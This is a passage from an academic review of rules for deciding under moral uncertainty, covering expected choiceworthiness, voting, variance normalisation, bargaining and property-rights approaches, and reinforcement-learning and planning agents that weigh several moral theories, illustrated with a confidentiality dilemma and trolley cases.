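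When there are more theories, the rule can favour a compromise. In one of their examples, a judge is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, call a retrial or acquit him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a utilitarian theory, which ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit; 0.34 in common-sense morality, which ranks them retrial, acquit, convict; and 0.31 in a duty-based theory, which ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict. Under the Borda rule, the retrial wins with 1.34 points, ahead of acquittal with 0.96 and conviction with 0.70. This seems right, since she is certain that a retrial is at least the second-best option.

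Voting theorists often prefer systems that always elect a candidate who would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote. The retrial would win under those systems too. But MacAskill and colleagues reject them because, under every such system, raising one's credence in a view can lead to a choice that the view ranks lower. This cannot happen under the Borda rule. In their example, a military commander is unsure about five moral views, and under one popular system of this kind she should send her soldiers out heavily armed. New arguments then raise her credence in one of the views from 1/16 to 1/4, and under the same system she should now bomb an ammunition factory instead, although that view ranks the bombing lower.

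Other points systems also pass this test. To single out the Borda rule, they add a condition called Cancellation, which says that all the options tie if the agent thinks the two options in every pair are equally likely to be the better one. An adviser with a credence of 0.5 in W would therefore have no reason to prefer asking. They answer the objection that the middle option is safer by replying that this would be a form of risk aversion, and that an agent who is neutral about risk under MEC should be neutral here too. The reply is convincing for theories that only rank options. Asking looks attractive to the adviser mainly because it is a slight wrong according to D and disclosure is a grave one, and a theory that only ranked the options could not include that difference.

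### Equal variance

For theories that measure gaps but share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance normalisation, which they call variance voting. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have a variance of 1, and then applies MEC.

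W's scores of 10, 6 and 0 have a mean of 5.33. Their squared distances from the mean are about 21.8, 0.4 and 28.4, which average 16.9, so the standard deviation is about 4.11. The same calculation for D gives a standard deviation of about 13.7.

| Option | W's score ÷ 4.11 | D's score ÷ 13.7 | Expected score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the secret | 2.43 | −2.19 | 0.58 |
| Ask the client's consent first | 1.46 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
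| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is still the best option. But a point on D is now worth only 0.30 points on W, so a breach of confidence counts for less than it did when we assumed a shared scale. Disclosure becomes the best option above a credence of about 0.68, compared with 0.875 before, and asking beats silence above 0.09, compared with 0.25. The units used for D's scores no longer affect the result, because multiplying all the scores by ten would also multiply their standard deviation by ten.

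Lockhart had proposed another way to put theories on an equal footing, which is to give every theory the same range between its best and worst options. For the adviser, this puts the threshold for disclosure at 0.70, close to the figure for equal variance. In other cases the two methods differ greatly. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory whose best option saves 10 billion lives and whose worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. The rest of her credence is in an absolutist theory that treats every lie as about as bad as an act can be and nearly everything else as fine. If the ranges over all possible options are equal, one lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as the agony of 10 billion people on the utilitarian one. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only one in a hundred million. Equal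 variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range.

MacAskill and colleagues also give two general arguments, which rest on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. One starts from a theory that scores all options equally and so has no influence on any choice. It represents a theory's scores as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. The distance from that point to the nearest point where all scores are equal is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. If this distance measures a theory's influence, then theories with equal influence have equal variance.

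The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose an agent does not yet know how she will divide her credence among theories. If her credence in one theory rose very slightly, her decisions would improve, in expectation, by that theory's own standard. Equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this expected improvement the same for every theory, provided that she uses the same normalised scores to make decisions and to measure the improvement.

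The geometric argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance meant the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning would support Lockhart's proposal to equalize ranges. The argument from voting power does not depend on how distance is measured, so it gives better support for equalizing variance.

When an agent has credence in some theories that measure the gaps between options and others that only rank them, they tentatively suggest treating a ranking theory's Borda points as scores and giving them the same variance as the other theories' scores. If D only ranked the adviser's options, disclosure would beat asking at any credence above about 0.56, so the adviser should disclose at 0.6. The relative sizes D assigns to the wrongs therefore still matter under variance normalisation, although its units do not.

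### Options that nobody would choose

Adding an option can change how the existing ones compare under the Borda rule, but not under MEC. Suppose the adviser could also hint at the secret, which scores 4 on W and −10 on D. Hinting is worse than asking on both theories, so the adviser should not hint. But hinting ranks between asking and disclosing on D, which widens the gap between them. With four options, asking gets 2 points under each theory, for a credence-weighted total of 2. Disclosing gets 3 under W and none under D, for a total of 1.8. The adviser should therefore ask, but should disclose if hinting is not an option.

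Variance normalisation has the same problem. Suppose that, instead of hinting, the adviser could publish the secret in a newspaper, which scores 8 on W and −60 on D. Disclosing privately is better than publishing on both theories, but the new option raises D's standard deviation from 13.7 to 24.4, while W's falls slightly, to 3.7. A point on D is now worth 0.15 points on W, and the threshold for disclosure drops to 0.52. At 0.6 the adviser should therefore disclose, but only because a much worse betrayal is also possible.

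How the adviser counts options can also change the threshold. If disclosing in person and disclosing by letter count as two options, the original threshold moves from 0.68 to 0.66. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a measure, or size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option then splits its measure and leaves the result unchanged, but the adviser has to decide how large each option is. The calculations above give all options equal measure. If silence instead had a measure of 0.05 and the other two original options shared the rest equally, the threshold would be about 0.57, and the adviser should disclose at 0.6.

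A measure does not help with hinting or publishing, because these are new options rather than parts of old ones. The agent could avoid the problem by normalising over every conceivable option, since the conversion rate would then be the same in every choice. They tentatively reject this because nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable ones. They add that the usual reasons for ignoring irrelevant options are weak here. In elections, sensitivity to such options gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, but this problem does not arise with moral theories, which are not agents. The rule also does not imply that publishing makes a private breach less serious, since it is a way to decide when there is no fact about how the theories' stakes compare. Even so, an adviser who has decided to ask would find it strange to change that decision on noticing that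 a newspaper might be interested.

### A parliament of theories

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) describes a model he developed with Toby Ord. An agent imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can make deals to win support, rather than only registering their preferences. The agent then does what the parliament decides.

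With 60 of 100 delegates, W could win every vote and ignore D. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that the parliament will pick an option by lottery, with chances proportional to the votes, when in fact it takes whichever option gets the most votes. The delegates then have a reason to seek every vote, so a minority has something to trade. In his example, someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but might give some of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to get their way on that one.

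In the confidentiality case, if all the delegates vote for their favourite option, W's delegates expect a score of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and D's expect 0.6 × (−30) = −18. Both sides would do better if some votes went to asking, but Bostrom does not specify how many. He calls the model a metaphor that is a bit underdetermined and probably not literally correct.

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to fill the gap. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The parties compare each possible agreement with a disagreement point, which is what they would get if the talks failed. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. To give more probable theories more bargaining power, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each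 gain to the power of the credence. For two theories this gives:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u is the agreement's score on a theory, d is the score of the disagreement point, and p is the credence. An agreement may be a lottery between options.

The formula doesn't require the theories to share a common scale. If all of D's scores were ten times larger, the product would rise by the same factor for every agreement, so the best agreement would stay the same. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either. If W became two theories with credences of 0.3 each, the product would include W's gain raised to the power of 0.3 twice, which equals the gain raised to the power of 0.6, as before.

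Suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery decides which theory gets its favourite option. The adviser then discloses with probability 0.6 and stays silent with probability 0.4, so the disagreement point is 6 on W and −18 on D. Asking also scores 6 on W, so W gains nothing from it. The theories can agree only on a lottery that discloses with some probability q and asks otherwise. W then gains 4q and D gains 16 − 28q, and the product to maximise is

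(4q)^0.6 × (16 − 28q)^0.4

It is largest when q = 0.6 × 16/28, or about 0.34. The adviser should therefore disclose with probability 0.34 and otherwise ask. This policy has an expected score of about 7.4 on W and −11.6 on D, which is better than the disagreement point on both theories.

An adviser might reasonably be reluctant to decide by lottery what to do about a client's secret. Without lotteries, asking is the only option that is at least as good as the disagreement outcome according to both theories. At a credence of 0.7, however, no single option meets this condition.

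Under Bostrom's trick, the adviser takes the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery. If the delegates bargain in this way, 34 of them vote for disclosure and 66 for asking, so the adviser asks. At a credence of 0.7, the same calculation gives 55 votes for disclosure and 45 for asking, so the adviser discloses. D's delegates would then have bargained for a 45 per cent chance of asking when there was no such chance.

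### Where the talks start

The answer depends heavily on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several candidates. Besides the lottery, these include the worst available score for each theory, even if no single option is worst on all of them, and the result of doing nothing. The table applies these to the adviser at a credence of 0.6, counting silence as doing nothing:

| If the talks fail | Score on W | Score on D | Agreement |
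|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks one theory's favourite | 6 | −18 | Disclose with probability 0.34, otherwise ask |
| Each theory gets its worst score | 0 | −30 | Ask |
| The adviser does nothing | 0 | 0 | Stay silent |

When silence is the disagreement point, D already has its best outcome and rejects every other proposal. This would hold even if the credence in D were 0.01, so this version gives an improbable theory a veto whenever that theory favours inaction, which clearly violates proportional say. The other two versions seem reasonable, but they give different answers on whether the adviser should run a one-in-three risk of breaking the confidence.

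Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only metaphorical, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point leads to a satisfactory bargaining theory. This weakens the case for preferring bargaining to MEC. Critics object that MEC depends on a conversion rate that moral theories do not specify, but bargaining depends on a disagreement point that is also missing from those theories.

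The disagreement point also determines whether irrelevant options affect the result. If it is the worst score on each theory, adding the option to publish the secret lowers D's disagreement score from −30 to −60. Disagreement is then worse according to D, and the adviser should disclose with probability 0.64 instead of asking. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow for a version that excludes any option if an alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on the rest. This version would exclude publishing. Publishing also has no effect in the lottery version, since it is not the best option on either theory.

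The 2019 draft of the paper tentatively concludes that at least one version of MEC is better than bargaining. The published version (2024) leaves open whether bargaining is better than a version of MEC that derives comparisons between theories from the structure of their scores, as variance normalisation does.

### Shares and property rights

Proportional say applies most directly when the agent has something to divide. In a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, Harry Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that strongly favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that strongly favours protecting future generations from climate change. Lloyd finds it plausible that she should give 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to climate. Under My Favourite Theory, she should give everything to health.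 She should also do so under MEC if each theory's favoured cause is, according to that theory, five times as valuable as the other, because every dollar moved from climate to health then raises the expected score.

Nash bargaining can produce the 60–40 split, but only under certain conditions. A risk-averse health theory will accept a smaller share to avoid the lottery, and in one of Lloyd's examples its share falls to half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much money its cause receives. Nash bargaining also requires every theory to treat risky options as expected utility theory does, and some duty-based theories do not.

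Lloyd instead proposes a property rights theory, in which the agent imagines that each moral theory owns a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it. The theories may spend their shares as they like, trade with each other and sign contracts. The banker's theories have nothing to trade, so each funds its own cause.

Contracts allow for compromise. Suppose two equally credible theories are each allotted 50 units of money. A unit scores 10 on a theory if it goes to that theory's favourite cause, −10 if it goes to the other theory's favourite, and 9 on both theories if it goes to a third cause. If each theory's share goes to its favourite, the effects cancel out and both score 0. If a contract commits all the money to the third cause, both score 900.

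When the agent has nothing to divide, the theories own lottery tickets. W would hold 60 per cent of the tickets and D 40 per cent, and the winner would decide what the adviser does. The theories can still make a contract before the draw, and Lloyd tentatively uses a rule called Position Maximin to set its terms. An agreement is eligible only if it leaves no theory worse off than the original lottery and the theories could not jointly improve on it. A theory's satisfaction with an eligible agreement is the share of eligible agreements that it ranks no higher than that one. The rule picks the agreement that makes the least satisfied theory as satisfied as possible. In the confidentiality case, the eligible agreements have the adviser disclose with a probability between 0 and 0.57 and otherwise ask. W prefers the highest probability and D the lowest, so the rule picks the midpoint, about 0.29.

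In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) defends a less formal version, in which an agent divides her time and money among imaginary sub-agents that each believe in one theory. He tentatively prefers it to MEC, partly because it makes moderate demands. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view of charity would give away about a tenth of her resources, or a little more. Under MEC she might have to give far more.

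One objection is that people do not divide resources this way when they are unsure about facts. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of having one disease and a 40 per cent chance of having another does not split the treatment budget 60–40 for that reason alone. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the banker holds up better on reflection than similar intuitions about factual doubt. He also argues that maximising expected value makes sense for repeated bets on a die because the wins and losses tend to even out, but that moral errors do not, since a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every other choice of the same kind.

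Moral doubt does differ from doubt about dice rolls, but so does some factual doubt. If bed nets wear out sooner than a donor expects, they wear out sooner for every family that receives them, so repeated donations won't even out the error. People who maximise expected value still do so in these cases. Lloyd's stronger argument is that moral theories have no common scale, in which case there is no expected value to maximise.

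### Stakes, later choices and moral information

Ignoring stakes is most damaging to proportional methods when there are only two options. Suppose the client is unreachable, so the adviser must either disclose the secret or stay silent. On a shared scale, MEC recommends disclosure only if the credence in W is above 0.75. Variance normalisation makes the gap between the two options equally large on both theories, so it recommends disclosure at any credence in W above 0.5, as does the Borda rule. Nash bargaining leads to disclosure with probability 0.6, whether the disagreement point is the lottery or the worst scores. The results for variance normalisation, the Borda rule and Nash bargaining would be the same if D's score for disclosure were −3,000.

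Plant illustrates the problem with someone choosing lunch who has a credence of 0.4 that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 that it is permissible. She could order 40 per cent of a salad and 60 per cent of a meat dish, or choose between the two by a lottery with those chances. Plant rejects both ideas because they ignore how much more is at stake under the theory that condemns eating meat. He suggests that the theories could bargain over several meals instead.

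Bargaining over several choices does make proportional methods sensitive to some stakes. Suppose the adviser, with the client still unreachable, must also decide whether to do a week of free work for a charity. Doing the work scores 20 on W and −1 on D, because it means breaking a minor promise, and declining scores 0 on both. If separate lotteries settle the two decisions, the expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 on W and 0.6 × (−30) + 0.6 × (−1) = −18.6 on D. If the bargain is instead that D decides about the secret and W decides about the charity, the adviser keeps the secret and does the work, which scores 20 on W and −1 on D. Both scores are higher than under the lotteries. The bargain gives D control of the decision where it has most at stake by its own standard, and nobody has to compare D's points with W's.

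The drawback is that what the adviser should do about the secret depends on whether the charity happens to need help. The agent's credences in the theories may also change before a bargain between them is complete. Lloyd holds that she should do whatever the theories would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This stops her past views from controlling her, but a theory can then make a concession today and get nothing for it later.

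Ignoring stakes also exposes these methods to Gustafsson's objection that they can lead to plans that are worse on every theory. In his example, a person is about to read a new moral argument. Under variance normalisation or the Borda rule, she would take the risky option, just as under My Favourite Theory, so her plan would be worth 3.4 on each theory instead of 4. Under Nash bargaining, she would take the risk with probability 0.6, and her plan would be worth 3.64 on both. She could avoid the loss by keeping one conversion rate for all her choices or by letting the theories agree on a plan before she reads the argument. Normalising over every conceivable option would provide such a rate, if anyone could calculate it.

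The methods also differ in how they value moral information. Under MEC on a shared scale, learning for certain whether W or D is true is worth 3.2 points to the adviser. With variance normalisation, it is worth about 2.6 points on W's scale if the conversion rate stays at 0.30. But if the adviser normalises over the options at hand, adding the option of investigating may change that rate. If the theories only rank options, there are no units for measuring the information's value.

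Lloyd works out how much consulting an infallible oracle is worth by supposing that each theory is certain of its own truth, and so expects the oracle to endorse it. In the confidentiality case, W expects about 7.1 from the property rights agreement and 10 from consulting the oracle, while D expects −10 and 0. Both therefore want to consult it if doing so lowers each theory's score by less than about 2.9 points on its own scale. In Lloyd's own example, which uses the theories that jointly fund a third cause, the oracle is worth exactly as much as under MEC. This result is useful, but one of the theories must be wrong about what the oracle will say. The adviser, who is unsure which, has to rely on an agreement that the theories reached only because each was overconfident.

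The table gives the recommendations for the adviser's original three options at two credences in W, and for the choice between disclosure and silence when the client is unreachable. Where an entry is a probability of disclosure, the adviser asks with the remaining probability, or stays silent with that probability when the client is unreachable.

| Rule | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.7 | Credence 0.6, client unreachable |
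|---|---|---|---|
| MEC on a shared scale | Ask | Ask | Stay silent |
| My Favourite Theory | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Borda rule | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Equal ranges | Ask | Tie between asking and disclosing | Disclose |
| Variance normalisation | Ask | Disclose | Disclose |
| Parliament whose delegates use Nash bargaining, with the lottery as disagreement point | Ask | Disclose | Disclose |
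| Nash bargaining from the lottery | Disclose with probability 0.34 | Disclose with probability 0.55 | Disclose with probability 0.6 |
| Nash bargaining from the worst scores | Ask | Disclose with probability 0.25 | Disclose with probability 0.6 |
| Nash bargaining from silence | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Property rights | Disclose with probability 0.29 | Disclose with probability 0.46 | Disclose with probability 0.6 |

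## Conflicting moral rewards in sequential decisions

So far the adviser has faced only one or two decisions at a time. A robot or a program makes many, and each one changes the choices it will face later. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, were the first to build agents that learn to act on several moral theories at once. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They replace the single reward of an ordinary Markov decision process with one for each moral theory, CW_i(s, a, s′), which is the choiceworthiness according to theory i of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.

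If the theories share a scale, the agent can add up the rewards, weighted by its credence p_i in each theory:

R(s, a, s′) = Σ p_i × CW_i(s, a, s′)

This is MEC applied to every step, and any standard learning algorithm can maximise the total. But like MEC, it depends on the scale of each theory's rewards. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied all of one theory's rewards by ten, which does not change the theory, the agent made different choices. They therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

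### Values that depend on later choices

In a single decision, a theory can score each option directly. Over many steps, the score of an action depends on what the agent will do next, and no single theory controls that. Ecoffet and Lehman define Q_i(s, a) as the total that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a now and afterwards follows the policy it actually has, which is a compromise between the theories. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) towards

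CW_i(s, a, s′) + γ × Q_i(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the compromise policy takes next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman set γ to 1 because their tasks are short. Q-learning, the most common learning rule, would instead set a′ to whichever next action is best according to theory i.

In the confidentiality case, suppose the client is unreachable and the adviser can disclose the secret only by first lying to a colleague to get a file. The lie itself scores 0 on the welfare theory, W, and −1 on the duty theory, D. At a credence of 0.6 in W, the adviser will not disclose under MEC, so the lie would achieve nothing. But if the adviser values the lie on each theory as though they will follow that theory in the next decision, it is worth 10 on W and −1 on D, and its weighted score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. The adviser would then lie to the colleague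 and keep the secret anyway. If the adviser instead assumes they will follow the compromise policy, the lie is worth 0 on W and −1 on D, so they do not tell it.

Ecoffet and Lehman produced this error in a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. Their agent moves around a small grid and can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it has to lie to a guard to get near him. Agents that used Q-learning often lied and then did not push. Agents that used the corrected rule almost never did this, and Ecoffet and Lehman attributed the few exceptions to unstable training.

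### Voting with a budget

The first method is Nash voting. A separate learner represents each theory, and every learner starts with the same number of votes, which it can cast for or against any action at any step. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each learner tries to get the best results according to its own theory, so the learners are trained toward a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own votes.

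Multiplying votes by credences is safer than giving more probable theories larger budgets. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and the credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. If each budget equalled the theory's credence, utilitarianism could cast a vote of at most √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and would beat the duty-based theory, whose limit would be √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Splitting the duty-based theory into two versions with credence 0.2 each would raise its combined vote to 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 and reverse the result, even though both versions favour the same action.

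In the basic test, the agent can divert the trolley from X people to one bystander. Diverting it scores −1 on both theories. Doing nothing scores −X on utilitarianism and 0 on the duty-based theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always prevailed, however many people were on the track, because each learner cast all its votes for its preferred action and had no later decision to save them for. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the learners saved votes if little was at stake in the first decision. The number of people then affected the outcome somewhat, much as bargaining over two decisions allowed the adviser's theories to trade the secret for the charity work.

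Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another test, the agent had three options:

| Option | Score on utilitarianism | Score on the duty-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories. Yet apart from minor artefacts, the agents either pushed the man or did nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman got some compromises when they hid from each learner during training which theory its opponent represented, and they infer that tactical voting is part of the problem. They also suggest that a learner might steer the agent into situations where its rivals have to use up their votes, but they did not test for this.

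### Normalising over a whole course of action

In their second method, variance voting, the votes have to reflect the theories' actual values. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Σ p_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where μ_i(s) is the average of theory i's values for the actions available in state s. The divisor σ_i is a standard deviation, as in variance normalisation for single choices, but Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the states the agent visits before taking the square root. They show that under simplifying assumptions, Nash voting turns into this rule if each learner has to vote in proportion to its true values.

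Averaging over states removes a weakness of the single-choice method, which ignores the stakes when there are only two options. During training, Ecoffet and Lehman's agents faced trolley problems with X people on the track, where X ranged from 1 to 10. In a simplified version with one decision, the values of the two actions typically differ by about 5.2 under utilitarianism and always by 1 under the duty-based theory. An agent with equal credence in both theories should then divert the trolley when X − 1 exceeds 5.2. If ten people are on the track, a credence of 0.37 in utilitarianism is enough to divert it, but if there are two, the agent needs 0.84.

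The drawback is that the right response to one trolley depends on the others the agent has encountered. If X had ranged up to 100 in training, the same calculation would give a typical utilitarian gap of about 57, and an agent with equal credences would let the trolley hit ten people. It is hard to see why worse accidents elsewhere should count against saving these ten.

A related weakness appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory. No agent ever chose it, but adding it led many agents to do nothing where they would otherwise have diverted the trolley. In the one-decision version, an agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of 0.78, up from 0.37, to save ten people. The new action increases the spread of the utilitarian values most, so utilitarianism loses influence, as D did when the adviser could publish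 the secret. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number of people at risk matter? | No, unless a second decision follows | Yes |
| Does the agent ever choose the compromise? | No | Yes, if the credences are fairly close |
| Does an option that neither theory favours change the choice? | No | Yes |

Ecoffet and Lehman do not choose between Nash voting and variance voting. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that every non-random voting rule has at least one of three defects: it can choose an option that every voter ranks below another, it can respond to irrelevant options, or it makes one voter a dictator. Variance voting avoids the first and third defects. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can have the first, but they offer no proof.

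Their results show how the rules behave in small, controlled cases. They trained each agent only once, for 10 million steps, and where training did not settle, they chose the result that looked most representative. Nash voting was often unstable. Variance voting settled in nearly every test, but they constructed a case where it cannot. In it, two theories have equal credence and disagree equally strongly about the first action. Each action leads to a situation that raises the variance of the theory favouring that action, so the other theory gains influence and the decision reverses. The agent switches back and forth for as long as training continues.

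Ecoffet and Lehman also set the credences by hand. They trained the agents on many different credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining, but the agents never revise them in response to evidence. Such an agent can apply MEC or a substitute, but it is Bayesian only in how it chooses. It also has no reason to seek moral advice, which was valuable to the adviser only because it could change the adviser's credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that future agents could learn their credences from experience, but do not say what would count as moral evidence.

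### What linear weights cannot select

Computer scientists already used multi-objective reinforcement learning for agents with several goals, such as speed and safety. It finds the policies that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another, but it does not determine which of them to use. To choose, an agent can multiply each moral theory's total reward for a policy by its credence in that theory, then pick the policy with the highest sum. Variance voting follows the same rule with weights of p_i / σ_i instead of the credences p_i, once the variances stop changing.

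Linear weighting of moral theories can exclude a compromise option no matter which weights are used. Suppose three options have values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under two theories. With weights w and 1 − w, the options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select the third, although it is the only option with positive value under both theories. If its values were (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

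A compromise can therefore win only if no lottery over the other options does better on both theories. In the test with three options, diverting the trolley can win only if X is above about 2.33. When X is between 2 and 2.33, diverting is still slightly better than doing nothing on utilitarianism and much better than pushing on the duty-based theory, but it does not win under any weights. The adviser's option of asking for consent easily meets this condition. It scores the same on W as the lottery that discloses with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays silent, and far better on D, where the lottery's expected score is −18. If asking scored −20 on D, MEC would never recommend it.

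A fair coin toss between the first two options has an expected value of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both theories. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can average 5 on each theory without a coin by alternating between those options. In a one-off choice, though, the coin toss always results in 10 on one theory and 0 on the other, and someone might choose (4, 4) to avoid that.

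Whether this is reasonable depends on the attitude to risk. If both theories rank lotteries by their expected scores, they both rank the coin toss above (4, 4), and rejecting the coin toss violates the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that a decision-maker should respect such agreement. Someone who gives extra weight to bad results, as Buchak's theory allows, could still defend choosing (4, 4). Under MEC, the coin toss is never better than both of the first two options. At equal credences all three score 5, and at any other credences one of the first two scores highest. Nash bargaining, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, maximizes the product of the two scores. It selects the coin toss if lotteries are available, since 5 × 5 = 25, and (4, 4) if they are not, since 4 × 4 = 16 and the other products are 0.

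### Whether a moral agent may leave a choice to chance

Ecoffet and Lehman object to random choice on more practical grounds. Under the simplest random rule, the agent draws a theory at each step, with probabilities equal to its credences, and does what that theory favours. They imagine an agent with a credence of 0.001 in a theory that opposes all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever. Under this rule, the chance that the agent has shut down the internet reaches about 63 per cent after 1,000 steps and keeps rising. The agent could instead draw once, before it starts, and follow that theory throughout. But the risk could still accumulate, because many teams may deploy such agents, each with its own draw, and a designer would trigger a new draw with every revision of the credences.

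This is a strong objection to giving every theory a chance of full control. It does not apply to a coin toss between two options that the agent has already checked, neither of which is a disaster on any theory with appreciable credence. People often accept lotteries of this kind, for example to allocate a scarce treatment between patients with equal claims. A coin toss is harder to justify in the confidentiality case, because a client whose secret was revealed that way could complain that nothing about her situation made the difference. If an agent's owners or regulators will ask it to justify its choices, a policy without chance is easier to defend, even if it has lower expected value.

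### Judging a plan by looking back from its outcomes

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude random policies, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethics. They also do without credences and expected choiceworthiness. They object to expected utility because it requires a single number for every outcome. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries count as being as bad as one death, which many people would deny.

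Their model, the multi-moral Markov decision process, represents each theory's moral information in its own form, such as a number for welfare or a yes or no for whether the agent broke a law. Designers rank the theories instead of assigning credences. A higher-ranked theory takes absolute priority, and equally ranked theories represent moral uncertainty. The adviser could not use credences of 0.6 and 0.4 here and would have to rank W and D equally or let one override the other.

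To choose between policies, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. Hansson proposes that people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether it was acceptable given what they knew at the time. Kolker and colleagues express this as a set of arguments. Each possible outcome of a policy provides an argument that the policy was right. An outcome of a rival policy defeats that argument on a given theory if two conditions hold:

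1. The rival outcome is better on that theory.
2. The rival policy was already expected to be better on that theory when the agent chose.

Because of the second condition, an agent that takes a good risk and is unlucky has nothing to regret. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the sum, over the moral theories, of the probability that it leads to an outcome whose argument is defeated. The agent picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

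One test of the method uses a case from the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it, and she may need it herself. In the simplest version, Hal has a 0.84 probability of dying if he waits for his next delivery. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, one of them dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1. Two moral theories rank equally: one judges outcomes by the number of deaths, and the other forbids all theft. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because every outcome in which Hal dies is unacceptable under the first theory. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because it is always unacceptable under the second, so Hal should wait.

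In the full experiment, time passes in ten-minute steps, the police may catch Hal on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. The program had to plan for 286 combinations of situation and time.

| Theories and their ranking | Hal's policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare rank equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranks first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranks first | Wait | 0 |
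| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on theft rank equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on uncompensated theft rank equally, above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 to the compensation, but Carla's welfare also has a lower rank in the last row, which could account for part of the fall. They did not test a rival method, though their figures allow a rough comparison with MEC. Hal's expected score is −8.93 if he steals and −10.21 if he waits, while Carla's is −1.10 if he steals and 0 if he waits. If these scores share a scale, MEC favours stealing when the credence in the theory that counts only Hal's welfare is above about 0.46. With equal credences, both methods favour stealing, but MEC also shows how close the decision is.

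The method's main weakness is that it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If Hal and Carla both risked a headache instead of death, with the same probabilities, waiting would still have a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing 1. In the confidentiality case, asking is unacceptable under W because disclosure is better, and under D because silence is better. Asking is only slightly worse than silence under D, but the method ignores this, so asking does no better than disclosure or silence. Like Nash voting, the method avoids needing a shared scale by discarding the information that makes compromise attractive.

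The method also lets a designer trace each decision to particular arguments, which would help an inquiry after an accident. It extends to non-moral goals as well. An investment program that always did the most ethical thing might give to charity until its owner was bankrupt, so Kolker and colleagues limit what the agent may spend before it reaches its goal. Each of their experiments took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but they expect computing time to grow exponentially with problem size. They recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

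### Moral rewards from a language model

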